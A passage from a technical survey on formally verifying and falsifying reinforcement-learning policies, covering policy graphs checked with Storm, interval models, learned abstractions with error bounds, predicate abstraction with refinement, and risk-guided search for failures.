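Storm can predict a crash that no recorded run contains, because the graph joins the first part of one run to the last part of another. Such predictions are valuable, and a good reason to build the graph, if the states in a node behave alike. Otherwise, joining runs produces errors like the ones in the table.

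Time limits create another problem because a node doesn't record how long the policy has been in it. Suppose a patient's glucose falls for ten steps and becomes dangerously low on the tenth, and the graph puts all the steps before the danger in one node. Nine out of ten transitions then stay in the node, and one leads to danger. The graph gives a probability of $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 0.41, that the danger arrives within five steps of entering the node, but the true probability is 0. For ten steps, it gives 0.65 instead of 1. This matters most in the dosing task, where Le and colleagues report that low glucose follows from a series of missteps rather than a single one.

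### Edges with too few visits

The edge probabilities are estimates, even if every node contains only states that behave alike. CAPS works from fewer than 500 recorded steps, so a ten-node graph averages at most about 50 visits per node. If no recorded visit to a node led to a crash, the graph has no edge from that node to a crash, and Storm treats that transition as impossible.

If the true probability of a crash is $p$ per visit, 50 independent visits will include no crash with probability $(1-p)^{50}$. This stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.058. At 95% confidence, the data therefore rule out only crash probabilities above 5.8% per visit. A run that passes through the node 20 times could crash with a probability of up to

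$$1 - (1 - 0.058)^{20} \approx 0.70.$$

A policy that crashes in 70% of such runs is thus compatible with a graph in which it never crashes.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the same expression, $(1-p)^y$ for $y$ visits, to bound the chance that a real transition has gone unseen. No number of visits can completely rule out a transition, so the calculation needs a lower limit on the probability of a real transition. If that limit is 0.001, it takes about 3,000 visits to be 95% confident that an unseen transition doesn't exist.

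The check has also given false reassurance in practice. After Le and colleagues added a shield to the policy, Storm found no violations in Maze or Navigation2, but a search by simulation still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

### Two ways of clustering the same policies

With CAPS graphs, Storm found between 5 and 11 violating trajectories in each of the three environments. Le and colleagues repeated the check with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. The two methods produced similar numbers of nodes. The table also gives each method's action fidelity, the share of nodes where the graph's action matches the policy's.

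| Environment | Violations, CAPS | Violations, k-means | Fidelity, CAPS | Fidelity, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 5–11 | 2 | over 83% | 60% |
| Maze | 5–11 | 0 | 51% | 36% |
| Dosing | 5–11 | 0 | 37% | 25% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the k-means graphs represent the policy too poorly for a reliable safety analysis. That seems right, since failures occurred in simulation in all three environments. But the same standard counts against the CAPS graphs for Maze and Dosing, whose fidelity is lower than the 60% that k-means reached in Navigation2.

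The effect of low fidelity on the verdict depends on how the edges were made. If they include every recorded transition of the policy, a wrong action label doesn't change the probabilities. But it suggests that the policy acts differently in different states of the node, and mixing such states caused the errors in the example with $x$ and $y$. If the edges follow only the action named in each node, the chain describes a different policy from the one being checked, so Storm's verdict could be wrong in either direction.

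Low fidelity also makes a counterexample less useful as an explanation. If mismatches are independent and all nodes are equally common, the probability that every action on a five-step path matches the policy's is $0.83^5$, or about 39%, in Navigation2 and below 1% in Dosing. The Dosing figure may understate how closely the graph follows the policy, because the agent chooses among 21 doses. If a match has to be exact, a dose of 3 units in the graph counts as a mismatch when the policy gives 3.5, just as a dose of 10 would.

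A graph with many impossible paths would also produce many counterexamples, so the larger number of violations does not by itself show that CAPS graphs are more accurate. Some of the 11 trajectories may show the same fault. For the cart, refuting a single probabilistic bound took 14 runs, all of which ended in the same kind of crash.

### Replaying the counterexample

With a simulator, an engineer can test a counterexample by running the policy from concrete states in the path's first node. In the example, replays from $a$ always reach the goal, which shows that the path is spurious, while replays from $b$ always crash. Le and colleagues call Storm's findings "formally verified counterexamples" but don't describe replaying them.

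A crash in a replay refutes the claim that the policy never crashes only if the replay started in a state the policy can reach. Starting in the middle of the path is easier but gives weaker evidence, because the policy might never reach that state on its own.

Refuting a probabilistic bound takes many replays. Suppose the bound is 0.05 and 8 out of 100 replays crash. A policy with a crash probability of exactly 0.05 would produce at least 8 crashes about 13% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a violation. Ten crashes would be much stronger evidence, since such a policy would produce 10 or more only about 3% of the time. The replays must also start from $a$ and $b$ in the proportions expected in use.

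Even many replays without a crash provide no evidence about failures that have no path in the graph. If the only data come from real patients and no good simulator exists, researchers cannot replay the counterexample, so it remains a hypothesis.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

The model can represent sampling error by giving each edge a range of probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes the Clopper–Pearson method as one way to construct these ranges. The method's interval contains the probabilities under which the observed count would not be too surprising. For 10 crashes in 100 visits, the 95% interval runs from about 4.9% to 17.6%.

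Storm can then compute the lowest and highest probability of a violation, as it did for the board game with the uncertain die. The check has three possible outcomes. If the crash probability lies between 0.049 and 0.176, the chain satisfies an upper bound of 0.2 and violates one of 0.04. The data are insufficient to decide a bound of 0.15, although the single estimate of 0.1 would have passed.

The final answer holds only if every interval is correct. *Robust Counterfactuals* therefore divides the permitted error evenly among the uncertain transitions, which widens every interval. For a node with 50 visits and no crash, the upper limit rises from 5.8% to 12.5% if 40 transitions share the 5% error. The probability of a crash in a run with 20 such visits could then be as high as 93%. The model must also include edges that nobody has observed, with intervals that start at zero. A graph built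 from a few hundred recorded steps will rarely pass a strict safety property, because so little data can't establish much about safety.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that intervals starting at zero also make verification harder. They study a broad class of properties, including requirements on endless runs, such as visiting a charging station again and again. If an interval includes both zero and positive values, the edge may or may not exist, and checking the property becomes similar to solving a game against an opponent who chooses the probabilities.

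Engineers can get narrower intervals if they know that several transitions have a common cause. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, write transition probabilities as expressions in shared parameters and estimate those parameters from all the data together. If a robot has the same chance of slipping everywhere, 40 nodes with 50 visits each provide 2,000 observations of that chance. If the robot never slips in those visits, the 95% upper limit is about 0.15%, compared with 5.8% from one node's 50 visits. The gain disappears if one patch of floor is wet, because the chance of slipping is then not the same everywhere.

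Intervals cannot correct the error caused by a bad clustering. In the example, the interval from 4.9% to 17.6% contains neither true crash probability (0 from $a$ and 1 from $b$). Recording 10,000 runs instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 9.4% to 10.6%, making the user more confident in an estimate that is wrong for both starts.

### Learned abstractions with an error bound

Measuring how badly an abstraction mixes different states requires another approach. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train a neural network to assign every concrete state to one of a finite number of latent states, which serve as nodes. They also train a model of the transitions between latent states and a distilled policy, which imitates the original but takes only the latent state as input. Their latent models have between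 512 and 65,536 states, few enough for model checkers to handle.

The quality of the abstraction depends on its transition loss, $L$. For each state that the distilled policy visits, one compares the true probabilities of the next latent state with those in the model. The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. $L$ is the average distance over all visits. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

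$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|V(s) - \bar V(\phi(s))\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the latent state assigned to $s$, $V$ is the discounted probability that the distilled policy reaches, say, a crash in the real environment, and $\bar V$ is the same quantity in the latent model.

The transition loss detects the bad merge of $x$ and $y$, which an interval does not. The graph gives $m$ a 0.9 chance of leading to the goal. The true chance is 1 from $x$ and 0 from $y$, so the distances from the graph's value are 0.1 and 0.9. Since $x$ accounts for 0.9 of the visits to $m$ and $y$ for 0.1, the loss at $m$ is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and recording more runs does not change it.

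Nobody can compute $L$ directly when the environment is unknown, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit. They run the distilled policy, look up the latent model's probability for each observed transition, and subtract the average probability from 1. About 33,400 steps are enough to estimate this limit to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, regardless of the number of states.

The estimate is safe but crude, because it also includes real randomness as error. If $x$ and $y$ were a single state with a true 10% chance of a crash, the model would be perfect and $L$ would be 0, but the estimate would still be $1 - (0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.18$, the same as for the bad merge.

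Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The estimated loss mostly ended up between 0.2 and 0.6. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, the bound is 99 times the loss, so even a loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8. That guarantees nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For a loss of 0.2, the bound is informative only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.83, and a crash ten steps ahead then has only about a sixth of its full weight. The abstractions may be much better than these bounds imply, but we can't use the theorem to show it.

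The bound also limits only the average error, so a large error in a rare state can remain even when the bound is small. A related bound covers any two states that share a latent state, but it multiplies the error by $1/\xi_1 + 1/\xi_2$, where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the two states' shares of visits. If each accounts for 1% of visits, the factor is 200. Both bounds are therefore weakest in rare situations, where a policy graph also has the largest gaps.

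The theorem requires that the abstraction never merge states with different labels. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by including the labels in the latent state, so a crash can't share a latent state with a near miss. They therefore have to know which states are unsafe, and a threshold on a learned critic would not establish that. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) reports a related danger from other research, that even an exact latent model can hide directions relevant to safety.

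These guarantees apply to the distilled policy, not the original network. In the experiments, the distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, but two policies that earn similar rewards can still fail in different rare cases. An engineer who wants the guarantees has to deploy the distilled policy.

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) improved the training by including the error bounds in the objective, whereas the earlier method minimised a substitute for the transition loss. The new method distils policies up to ten times faster, and they used the resulting models to verify properties about the time until a failure. Some distilled policies outperformed the originals, which confirms that distillation can change a policy's behaviour.

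Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, avoid distillation by training the policy on the abstraction from the beginning. This removes the gap between the policy that runs and the one under verification, but it can't help with a network that someone has already trained. They also prove a bound for the start of a run instead of an average over all visited states:

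$$\bigl|V_{start} - \bar V_{start}\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{L \times \text{average run length}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The estimated losses range from 0.32 to 0.78. With a discount of 0.99 and runs of 100 steps, even the lowest loss gives a bound of 3,200.

The model's predictions can still be accurate when the bound is useless. Delgrange and colleagues compared the predicted discounted probability of success with the average over 30 simulations, in a grid world and in the video game Doom:

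| Environment | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, 8 opponents | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 opponents | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 opponents | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Grid world, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid world, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 0.346 | 0.008 |

The predictions for Doom are close, but two of the predictions for the grid world are more than 40 times too high. In the grid world with 9 rooms and 3 lives, the agent reached the goal in 70% of simulations. The model may therefore have been wrong mainly about how long the agent needs, since a success after 400 steps counts for only 0.018 at this discount. Only the simulations revealed the error, and an error in timing would still matter for a property with a time limit.

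## Abstractions that guarantee their verdict

Delgrange and colleagues prove error bounds for their latent models, but the bounds are mostly too loose to use. An abstraction can also give a guarantee without an error estimate if it never understates the policy's probability of failure. If the abstraction's probability of failure is within a given limit, so is the policy's. An over-approximation has this property because it includes everything the policy can do in the modelled environment, and possibly more.

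*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2021) introduced policy predicate abstraction, a method that uses over-approximations for neural network policies. As in the graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, two states share a node if every predicate has the same value in both. The predicates are linear constraints on the state variables, such as $x \le y$. This first version ignored probabilities and checked only whether the policy could reach an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to properties with a probability bound.

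### One state is enough for an edge

The edges of a policy graph record how often something happened. In an over-approximation they record what can happen, so a transition belongs in the abstraction if even one concrete state in the node permits it under the policy. Leaving out some bookkeeping, a node $A$ gets a choice $\hat\mu$, which is a set of probabilities for the next node, exactly if

$$\exists\, s \in A:\quad \hat\mu(B) = \sum_{s' \in B} Tr(s,\pi(s))(s') \quad \text{for every node } B.$$

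The abstraction keeps each concrete state's probabilities separate instead of averaging them with those of neighbouring states. A node whose states behave differently therefore has several choices, which makes the abstraction an MDP instead of a Markov chain. The choices represent different states the policy might be in, not different actions. A program then computes the probability of failure, assuming that an imaginary adversary always makes the most dangerous choice.

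In the last section's example, averaging over recorded runs gave the merged node $m$ a crash probability of 0.1, although one of its states always leads to the goal and the other always leads to a crash. In the over-approximation, $m$ has two choices, one for each state. The maximum crash probability is therefore 1 from either start, which is exact for one and far too high for the other, but does not underestimate the risk for either.

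The maximum can never be too low, and a short induction shows why. Let $u_h(s)$ be the policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps of $s$, and let $\hat u_h(A)$ be the abstraction's maximum from the node $A$ that contains $s$. A node counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, so the claim $u_h(s) \le \hat u_h(A)$ holds for $h = 0$ and whenever $s$ itself is unsafe. Otherwise, the policy's transition from $s$ is one of the choices in $A$, and

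$$u_h(s) = \sum_{s'} Tr(s,\pi(s))(s')\,u_{h-1}(s') \;\le\; \sum_B \hat\mu(B)\,\hat u_{h-1}(B) \;\le\; \hat u_h(A).$$

The first inequality uses the claim for $h-1$ steps, and the second holds because the adversary picks the worst choice. Letting $h$ grow extends the result to properties without a time limit. The upper bound is valid for any set of predicates, but a poor set makes it too high to be useful.

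To find the edges, the program uses a constraint solver to check whether a node contains a state where the network chooses a given action and that action leads to a given next node. The solver either produces such a state or proves that none exists. Each ReLU neuron in the network adds a constraint with two cases, one for negative inputs and one for positive. Each check covers a single decision, so it needs only one copy of the network. To save time, the program first lets whole-number variables take any real value. If this easier problem has no solution, the exact one has none either.

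### Starting coarse and splitting nodes

In the earliest experiments, the researchers supplied the predicates by hand. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises this for adding greatly to the testing effort. If there are too few predicates, each node covers a large region and solver queries take a lot of computation, but if there are too many, the number of nodes grows very rapidly.

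Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), automated the choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique in software verification:

1. Start with very few predicates, for example only the one that defines the unsafe states.
2. Build the abstraction and search it for a counterexample. If there is none, the policy is safe.
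3. Test whether the policy can really produce the counterexample in the modelled environment. If it can, the policy is unsafe.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious. Add predicates that split the nodes responsible, and go back to step 2.

Without probabilities, a counterexample is a single path, which can be spurious because of either the environment or the policy. Suppose a node contains all states in which a cart's speed is between 3 and 8, and the abstraction has a path on which the cart enters this node, accelerates and hits a wall. Suppose also that the cart always enters the node at speed 4. If the wall is too far away to hit from there, the environment rules out the path, whatever the policy does. If accelerating at speed 4 would make the cart hit the wall but the network brakes at that speed, the policy rules out the path. The abstraction then includes the edge only because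 the network accelerates at speed 8.

If the policy is the reason, the program compares the state the path reaches (speed 4) with the state that justifies the edge (speed 8) and adds a predicate that separates them, "speed < 8". It also traces this predicate backwards along the path. If the previous action raised the speed by 2, "speed < 8" after the action is equivalent to "speed < 6" before it, so the program adds "speed < 6" too.

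Such a cut only roughly locates the point where the network's choice changes. If the network accelerates at every speed from 6 upwards, speeds 6 and 7 still share a node with 4, and separating them from 4 may take more rounds. But every round separates at least two concrete states that shared a node before. Since the number of states is finite, the loop must eventually end with a correct verdict. In the worst case, it ends with one state per node, and the abstraction is then no smaller than the original state space.

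The 2023 experiments covered 27 policies for three kinds of planning puzzle. They treated every random outcome as possible, so a policy was safe only if no run could reach an unsafe state. With limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, the program proved 14 policies safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the networks for nuXmv, a general model checker. Its methods found the same six unsafe policies, three of them faster, but proved none of the others safe. The unsafe runs had at most four steps, so a search could find them after examining little of the policy's behavior, whereas a proof of safety has to account for every run.

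### Why a path is not enough

Refuting a probability bound usually takes a set of runs, as with the cart's 14 crashing runs. In *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) require all the runs to start from one state. They obtain the smallest such set by collecting runs from most to least probable. Probabilities multiply along a run, so their negative logarithms add up like distances, and an algorithm that finds the shortest paths through a network can list the most probable runs.

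If the bound is strict, a finite set of runs is not always enough to prove a violation. The cart in the corridor crashes with probability exactly 0.2, so it violates "the probability of ever crashing is less than 0.2". But any finite set of its crashing runs has a total probability below 0.2, so only the infinite set of all its crashing runs proves the violation. For an "at most" bound, a finite set is always enough, though it can be enormous. Han and colleagues therefore also describe whole families of runs with one expression. For the cart, "stay in the corridor any number of times, then crash" covers every crashing run.

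Several abstract paths can leave the same node even though the corresponding concrete runs start from different states in that node, which violates the condition that all runs start from one state. *Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) showed how to detect this for probabilistic systems in general, before anyone applied the technique to neural policies.

Suppose a cart crosses an icy junction, where it skids left with probability 0.3, skids right with probability 0.3 and otherwise gets through. A box stands either on the left or on the right, and the cart crashes if it skids towards the box. None of the predicates depends on the box's position, so the start node contains states with the box on either side, and so do the nodes "skidded left" and "skidded right". Each of these two nodes therefore contains a state that leads to a crash, and the adversary can choose that state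 in both.

| | Crash after skidding left | Crash after skidding right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the left | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Box on the right | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Abstraction | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the bound is 0.5, the abstraction violates it. Each of its two crashing paths is possible, so testing them separately reveals no problem, but no single starting state allows both.

To detect this, a solver finds the start state that permits the most probable combination of the collected paths, which here has probability 0.3. The program then adds the probability of any crashing paths in the abstraction that it hasn't collected yet. There are none here, so the total stays at 0.3, below the bound, and the counterexample is spurious. The program splits the start node by the position of the box. Because the box never moves, the new predicate also separates the states after the skid. The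 abstraction's maximum crash probability falls to 0.3, which proves the property.

The policy can cause the same problem. Suppose boxes stand on both sides, and a skidding cart hits one only if it accelerates. The environment would then allow a crash on either side from the same start. But if the network accelerates after a left skid only when the cart's load is light, and after a right skid only when it is heavy, the probability of a crash is again 0.3 from every start. Vinzent and colleagues therefore distinguish four sources of spuriousness:

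| | Ruled out by the environment | Ruled out by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A single path | No sequence of actions produces the path. | The path could occur, but the network chooses a different action somewhere along it. |
| The joint probability | No start state permits enough of the paths, whatever the actions. | Some start state would permit enough of them, but not under this network's choices. |

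Their program tests the environment first, because those tests don't involve the network and take much less computation. Its final test, for joint probability under the policy, is deliberately incomplete. It takes one set of paths with the highest total probability and checks whether the policy can produce all of them from a single start. If it can't, a different set might still exceed the bound, so the program may split nodes even though the counterexample was real. This wastes time, but Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still terminates with the correct answer.

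### Probability bounds for 32 policies

For the probabilistic experiments, Vinzent and colleagues changed the puzzles so that accidents could happen by chance. In Blocksworld, for instance, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and a state is unsafe if too many are on it. In Transport, a truck that loads more than one package may drop one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each.

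Besides checking a given bound, the program can close in on the failure probability from both sides. The abstraction provides the upper limit, and sets of paths that the policy can really produce provide the lower one. The program moves the bound in steps of 0.05 and keeps the predicates it has already found. The result describes the worst permitted start state, not an average over starts. These are some of the intervals for policies that ignore the cost of moves:

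| Task | Neurons per layer | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 h |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 h |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 h |
| 4 blocks, unavailable actions filtered out | 32 | 0.19 to 1 | unfinished |
| 8-tile sliding puzzle | 32 | 0.1 to 1 | unfinished |

The program completed 16 of the 32 instances within 12 hours and 4 GB. It narrowed the interval to less than 0.3 in five of the others, but in another ten it established only that the failure probability was at least 0.1.

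Policies with a filter, which choose only among the actions available in a state, were especially hard to verify, and verification ran out of time or memory in 9 of 13 cases. COOL-MC evaluates the policy one state at a time, so it can handle unavailable actions with a fixed rule and almost no extra computation. A solver that processes a whole node at once must account for which actions are available in each part of it. Counterexamples for filtered policies also tended to contain many improbable paths. In eight instances, most of them filtered, the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths.

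Vinzent and colleagues also gave the task to five general model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. They wrote each network into the model as an extra component that computes the neuron values, and rounded those values for tools that accept only whole numbers. The model checkers failed on every instance except a 6-block policy with 16 neurons per layer. Storm solved that instance in 180 seconds, while the new program took less than 80.

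This shows that encoding a network into a general model checker works badly. It doesn't show how COOL-MC would have done, because COOL-MC keeps the network outside the model. Vinzent and colleagues say that enumerating the whole state space is infeasible for all these puzzles, but COOL-MC visits only the states the policy reaches. It would have difficulty with the start condition, which can permit a great many start states, because it would have to explore every one.

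The experiments also provide little evidence about strict safety requirements. The lower limit was at least 0.1 for all 32 policies, so none of them could have met a bound of 0.01. In 10 of the 16 completed instances, the worst-case failure probability was 0.95 or more. The program can evidently prove that a policy fails less than 19% of the time, but it remains untested whether it could prove "less than 1%" for a better policy. The closest evidence is the 2023 proofs that no unsafe run exists, but those are for versions of the puzzles without these accidents.

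### Continuous states and a few steps

Policy predicate abstraction requires whole-number variables with fixed limits. An earlier line of work handles continuous quantities, such as the angle of a pole, but only for a limited number of steps. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), verify controllers whose commands sometimes misfire. In their experiments, each action runs twice with probability 0.2, and the environment is otherwise deterministic and known. Seven steps from one start state can produce at most $2^7 = 128$ different runs. A computer can list these, but it can't do so for every start state because there are infinitely many.

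Bacci and Parker's abstract states are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for every variable. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, cuts each box into parts in which the network always chooses the same action. To check a given action, it adds to the network a layer whose output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive elsewhere, then computes limits on this output over the box. If the limits are −3 and −1, the network chooses the action everywhere in the box. If they are 1 and 5, it never does. If they are −3 and 5, the algorithm halves the box along its longest side and repeats the check on each half.

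MOSAIC then computes a box that contains every possible next state, but the box also includes states that the real system can't reach. Suppose a cart's position is between 0 and 1 metre, its speed is between 1 and 2 metres per second, and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. The next position is between 0.1 and 1.2 metres. The new box therefore includes a cart at 1.2 metres with a speed of 1 metre per second, although a cart this slow can't get beyond 1.1 metres. Later steps start from the enlarged box and enlarge it further. Marzari and colleagues describe the same growth in a related method that also tracks sets of reachable states.

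The boxes and the chances of a misfire form an MDP, and PRISM computes its maximum failure probability. Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons. The analysis reached seven steps in both cases. The pendulum's abstraction grew to about 225,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes, while the cart's had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. Splitting the start boxes that had high bounds on failure probability into smaller ones revealed more regions from which the pendulum was certain not to fail within seven steps.

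In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) then studied policies that choose actions at random. The probability of an action varies within an abstract state, so each edge gets a range instead of a number. An optimiser derives these ranges from the network's weights, so they don't depend on a confidence level, unlike the intervals built from samples. For each action, it finds the lowest and highest value of its output neuron. If the value for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the value for accelerating between 0 and 1, the probability of braking is at most $e^2/(e^2+e^0) \approx 0.88$ and at least $e^1/(e^1+e^1) = 0.5$. The algorithm splits the abstract state until the range is narrower than a chosen threshold.

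The 2022 version also allows shapes with slanted sides. These can exclude impossible combinations, like the slow cart at 1.2 metres, that a box has to include. To save time, the algorithm can merge a new abstract state into an earlier one that contains it, which makes the abstraction coarser. These choices had a large effect on the results:

| Task | Steps | Shape, width threshold, merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
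|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | boxes, 0.1, merged | 0.63 | 30 |
| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | octagons, 0.1, merged | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | boxes, 0.5, merged | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, 0.33, not merged | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes, 0.5, merged | 0.057 | 71 |

The ball policy cannot fail within 20 steps from any permitted start, yet the upper bound on its failure probability computed with boxes is 0.63. Both bounds on the cruise control policy are correct, but an engineer who saw only the 0.62 bound would probably reject a policy that fails at most 3.1% of the time. An upper bound depends on the abstraction as well as the policy, and Bacci and Parker compute no lower bound that would separate the two effects. Their method can therefore certify that a policy is safe but can't show that one is unsafe. It is also limited to short horizons,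 typically at most six or seven steps for the pendulum and the car within a three-hour limit.

### The price of a proof

All these proofs need an exact model of what each action does in the environment. Recorded runs are enough to build a policy graph but not an over-approximation. The solver also needs the network's weights, whereas COOL-MC does not. The programs of Vinzent and colleagues handle only feedforward networks with ReLU units. Each of their proofs holds for one start condition, so a different condition requires running the program again.

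The finished abstraction is also hard to read. The 2023 proofs of safety used between 19 and 128 predicates, compared with the 11 that Montese and colleagues chose by hand to describe traffic. Many of the 2023 predicates are conditions like "speed < 8", chosen to separate two particular states, and versions of these conditions traced back over several steps. Unlike CAPS labels, the predicates are true of every state in a node, but they may not describe any situation a driver or engineer would recognise.

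An over-approximation doesn't record how often each transition occurs. Suppose a policy proceeds safely from all but one of a node's million states and crashes from that one. The over-approximation shows the safe transition and the crash simply as two possible choices. A safety proof has to include the crash, however rare, but someone who wants to know what the policy usually does needs the frequencies that a policy graph records.

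Vinzent and Hoffmann suggested in 2021 that users could treat a small abstraction as a summary of the policy and refine it to see more detail, but left this to future work. Since the guarantee holds for any set of predicates, an engineer could start the loop with familiar ones, such as "closer than 5 metres", as long as they are linear constraints on the model's variables. The loop would then add its own predicates only where the familiar ones are too coarse for a proof. Counting simulated runs of the policy on the same nodes would supply the missing frequencies without affecting the guarantee.

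Counterexamples are easier to read than the abstraction, at least when the model has no probabilities. In the 2023 experiments, an unsafe verdict came with a concrete run of one to four steps that anyone could replay. With probabilities, a counterexample may be a set of paths, and a set of 10,000 is no use to a reader even if every path is real. Expressions like the one that covers all the cart's crashes could shorten such a set. Vinzent and colleagues propose testing compact descriptions of this kind, though mainly to make the analysis faster.

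## Searching for failures with risk estimates

Falsification needs only a simulator, not the exact environment model that policy predicate abstraction requires. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that falsification can succeed without covering every initial state, because one failing run is enough. The main difficulty is finding such a run when failures are rare.

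Finding a failure by random simulation can take more episodes (complete runs) than training did. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, random testing needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

Uesato and colleagues shortened the search by using data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. They trained a network on this data to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The search then draws many ordinary starting conditions and runs the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability. In the median case, it found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and a crash of a simulated racing car after 5 instead of 1,000. This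 works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If training removed all of those and left a new kind, the network would lead the search to choose the wrong starting conditions.

A search that favours dangerous starts no longer measures how often the policy fails, but a correction can recover that number. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of starting condition $x$, $q(x)$ is its probability in the search, and $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate after $n$ episodes is

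$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t.$$

Suppose 1% of roads are icy but the search picks icy roads half the time, and 20 of its 1,000 episodes end in a crash, all on ice. Each crash counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a crash, so the estimated crash probability is $20 \times 0.02/1{,}000 = 0.0004$, compared with a raw crash rate of 0.02 in the search. A poor predictor makes this estimate noisier but not biased, as long as the search has some chance of selecting every start that can fail.

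### From a risky state to a flag

Le and colleagues start their search when Storm finds no violation in the policy graph. Two learned guides direct the search. One is the risk critic, which predicts future safety cost, and the other measures how unfamiliar a state is. The procedure is:

1. Rank the recorded states by estimated risk and take the $N$ riskiest as starting points.
2. From each starting point, let the policy choose an action.
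3. Measure how unfamiliar this state and action are, compared with the recordings.
4. If they are familiar, alter the state slightly and let the policy choose again. Repeat until the pair is unfamiliar or the number of alterations reaches a limit.
5. If the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, flag a violation and end the episode.
6. Otherwise, carry out the action in the simulator and go back to step 2 with the next state.

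Step 3 uses five neural networks, called encoders, which each turn a state and an action into a point in an abstract space. The encoders should agree about pairs that resemble the recordings and disagree about others, so their largest disagreement serves as the measure of unfamiliarity:

$$U(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert E_i(s,a) - E_j(s,a)\rVert^2.$$

Step 4 moves the state in the direction that most increases the agent's value error:

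$$s' = s + \alpha\,\nabla_s\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{next},a') - Q(s,a)\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects, $r$ is the reward for the step, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Suppose the agent expects 10, receives 1, and then expects 5 from the next state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the corrected value is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, so the error is 4.5. Le and colleagues take a large error as a sign that the agent understands the state poorly.

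That is plausible, but $Q$ predicts reward, not safety cost, so the error can be large just because the agent underestimates the reward from a harmless shortcut. Chance produces errors too. If a car slips on half of its attempts to cross an icy patch, the value after one attempt will differ from the prediction, even when the prediction is right on average. Only the choice of starting points and the final flag depend on estimates of danger.

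### What a flag proves

Le and colleagues count the flags from step 5 as violations. Like the "unsafe" labels in their graph, a flag marks a prediction rather than an actual collision. The critic learned from recorded transitions, and the search deliberately moves away from them, so the flags depend on the critic where it has the least data.

The policy may also be unable to reach the altered state. In the insulin task, a state includes current and past glucose readings, gut absorption and meals. Following the gradient changes these numbers without accounting for how they depend on one another. The altered state could pair a current reading of 60 with a reading of 180 from ten minutes earlier, a fall far too fast for a real patient. A bad dose in that state would be little evidence about the policy's safety in use.

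The algorithm also omits a step that sets the simulator to the altered state. The policy chooses an action for the altered state, but the simulator carries out that action from its own unaltered state. As printed, the algorithm would therefore test how the policy responds to false sensor readings. The actual program may well include the missing step.

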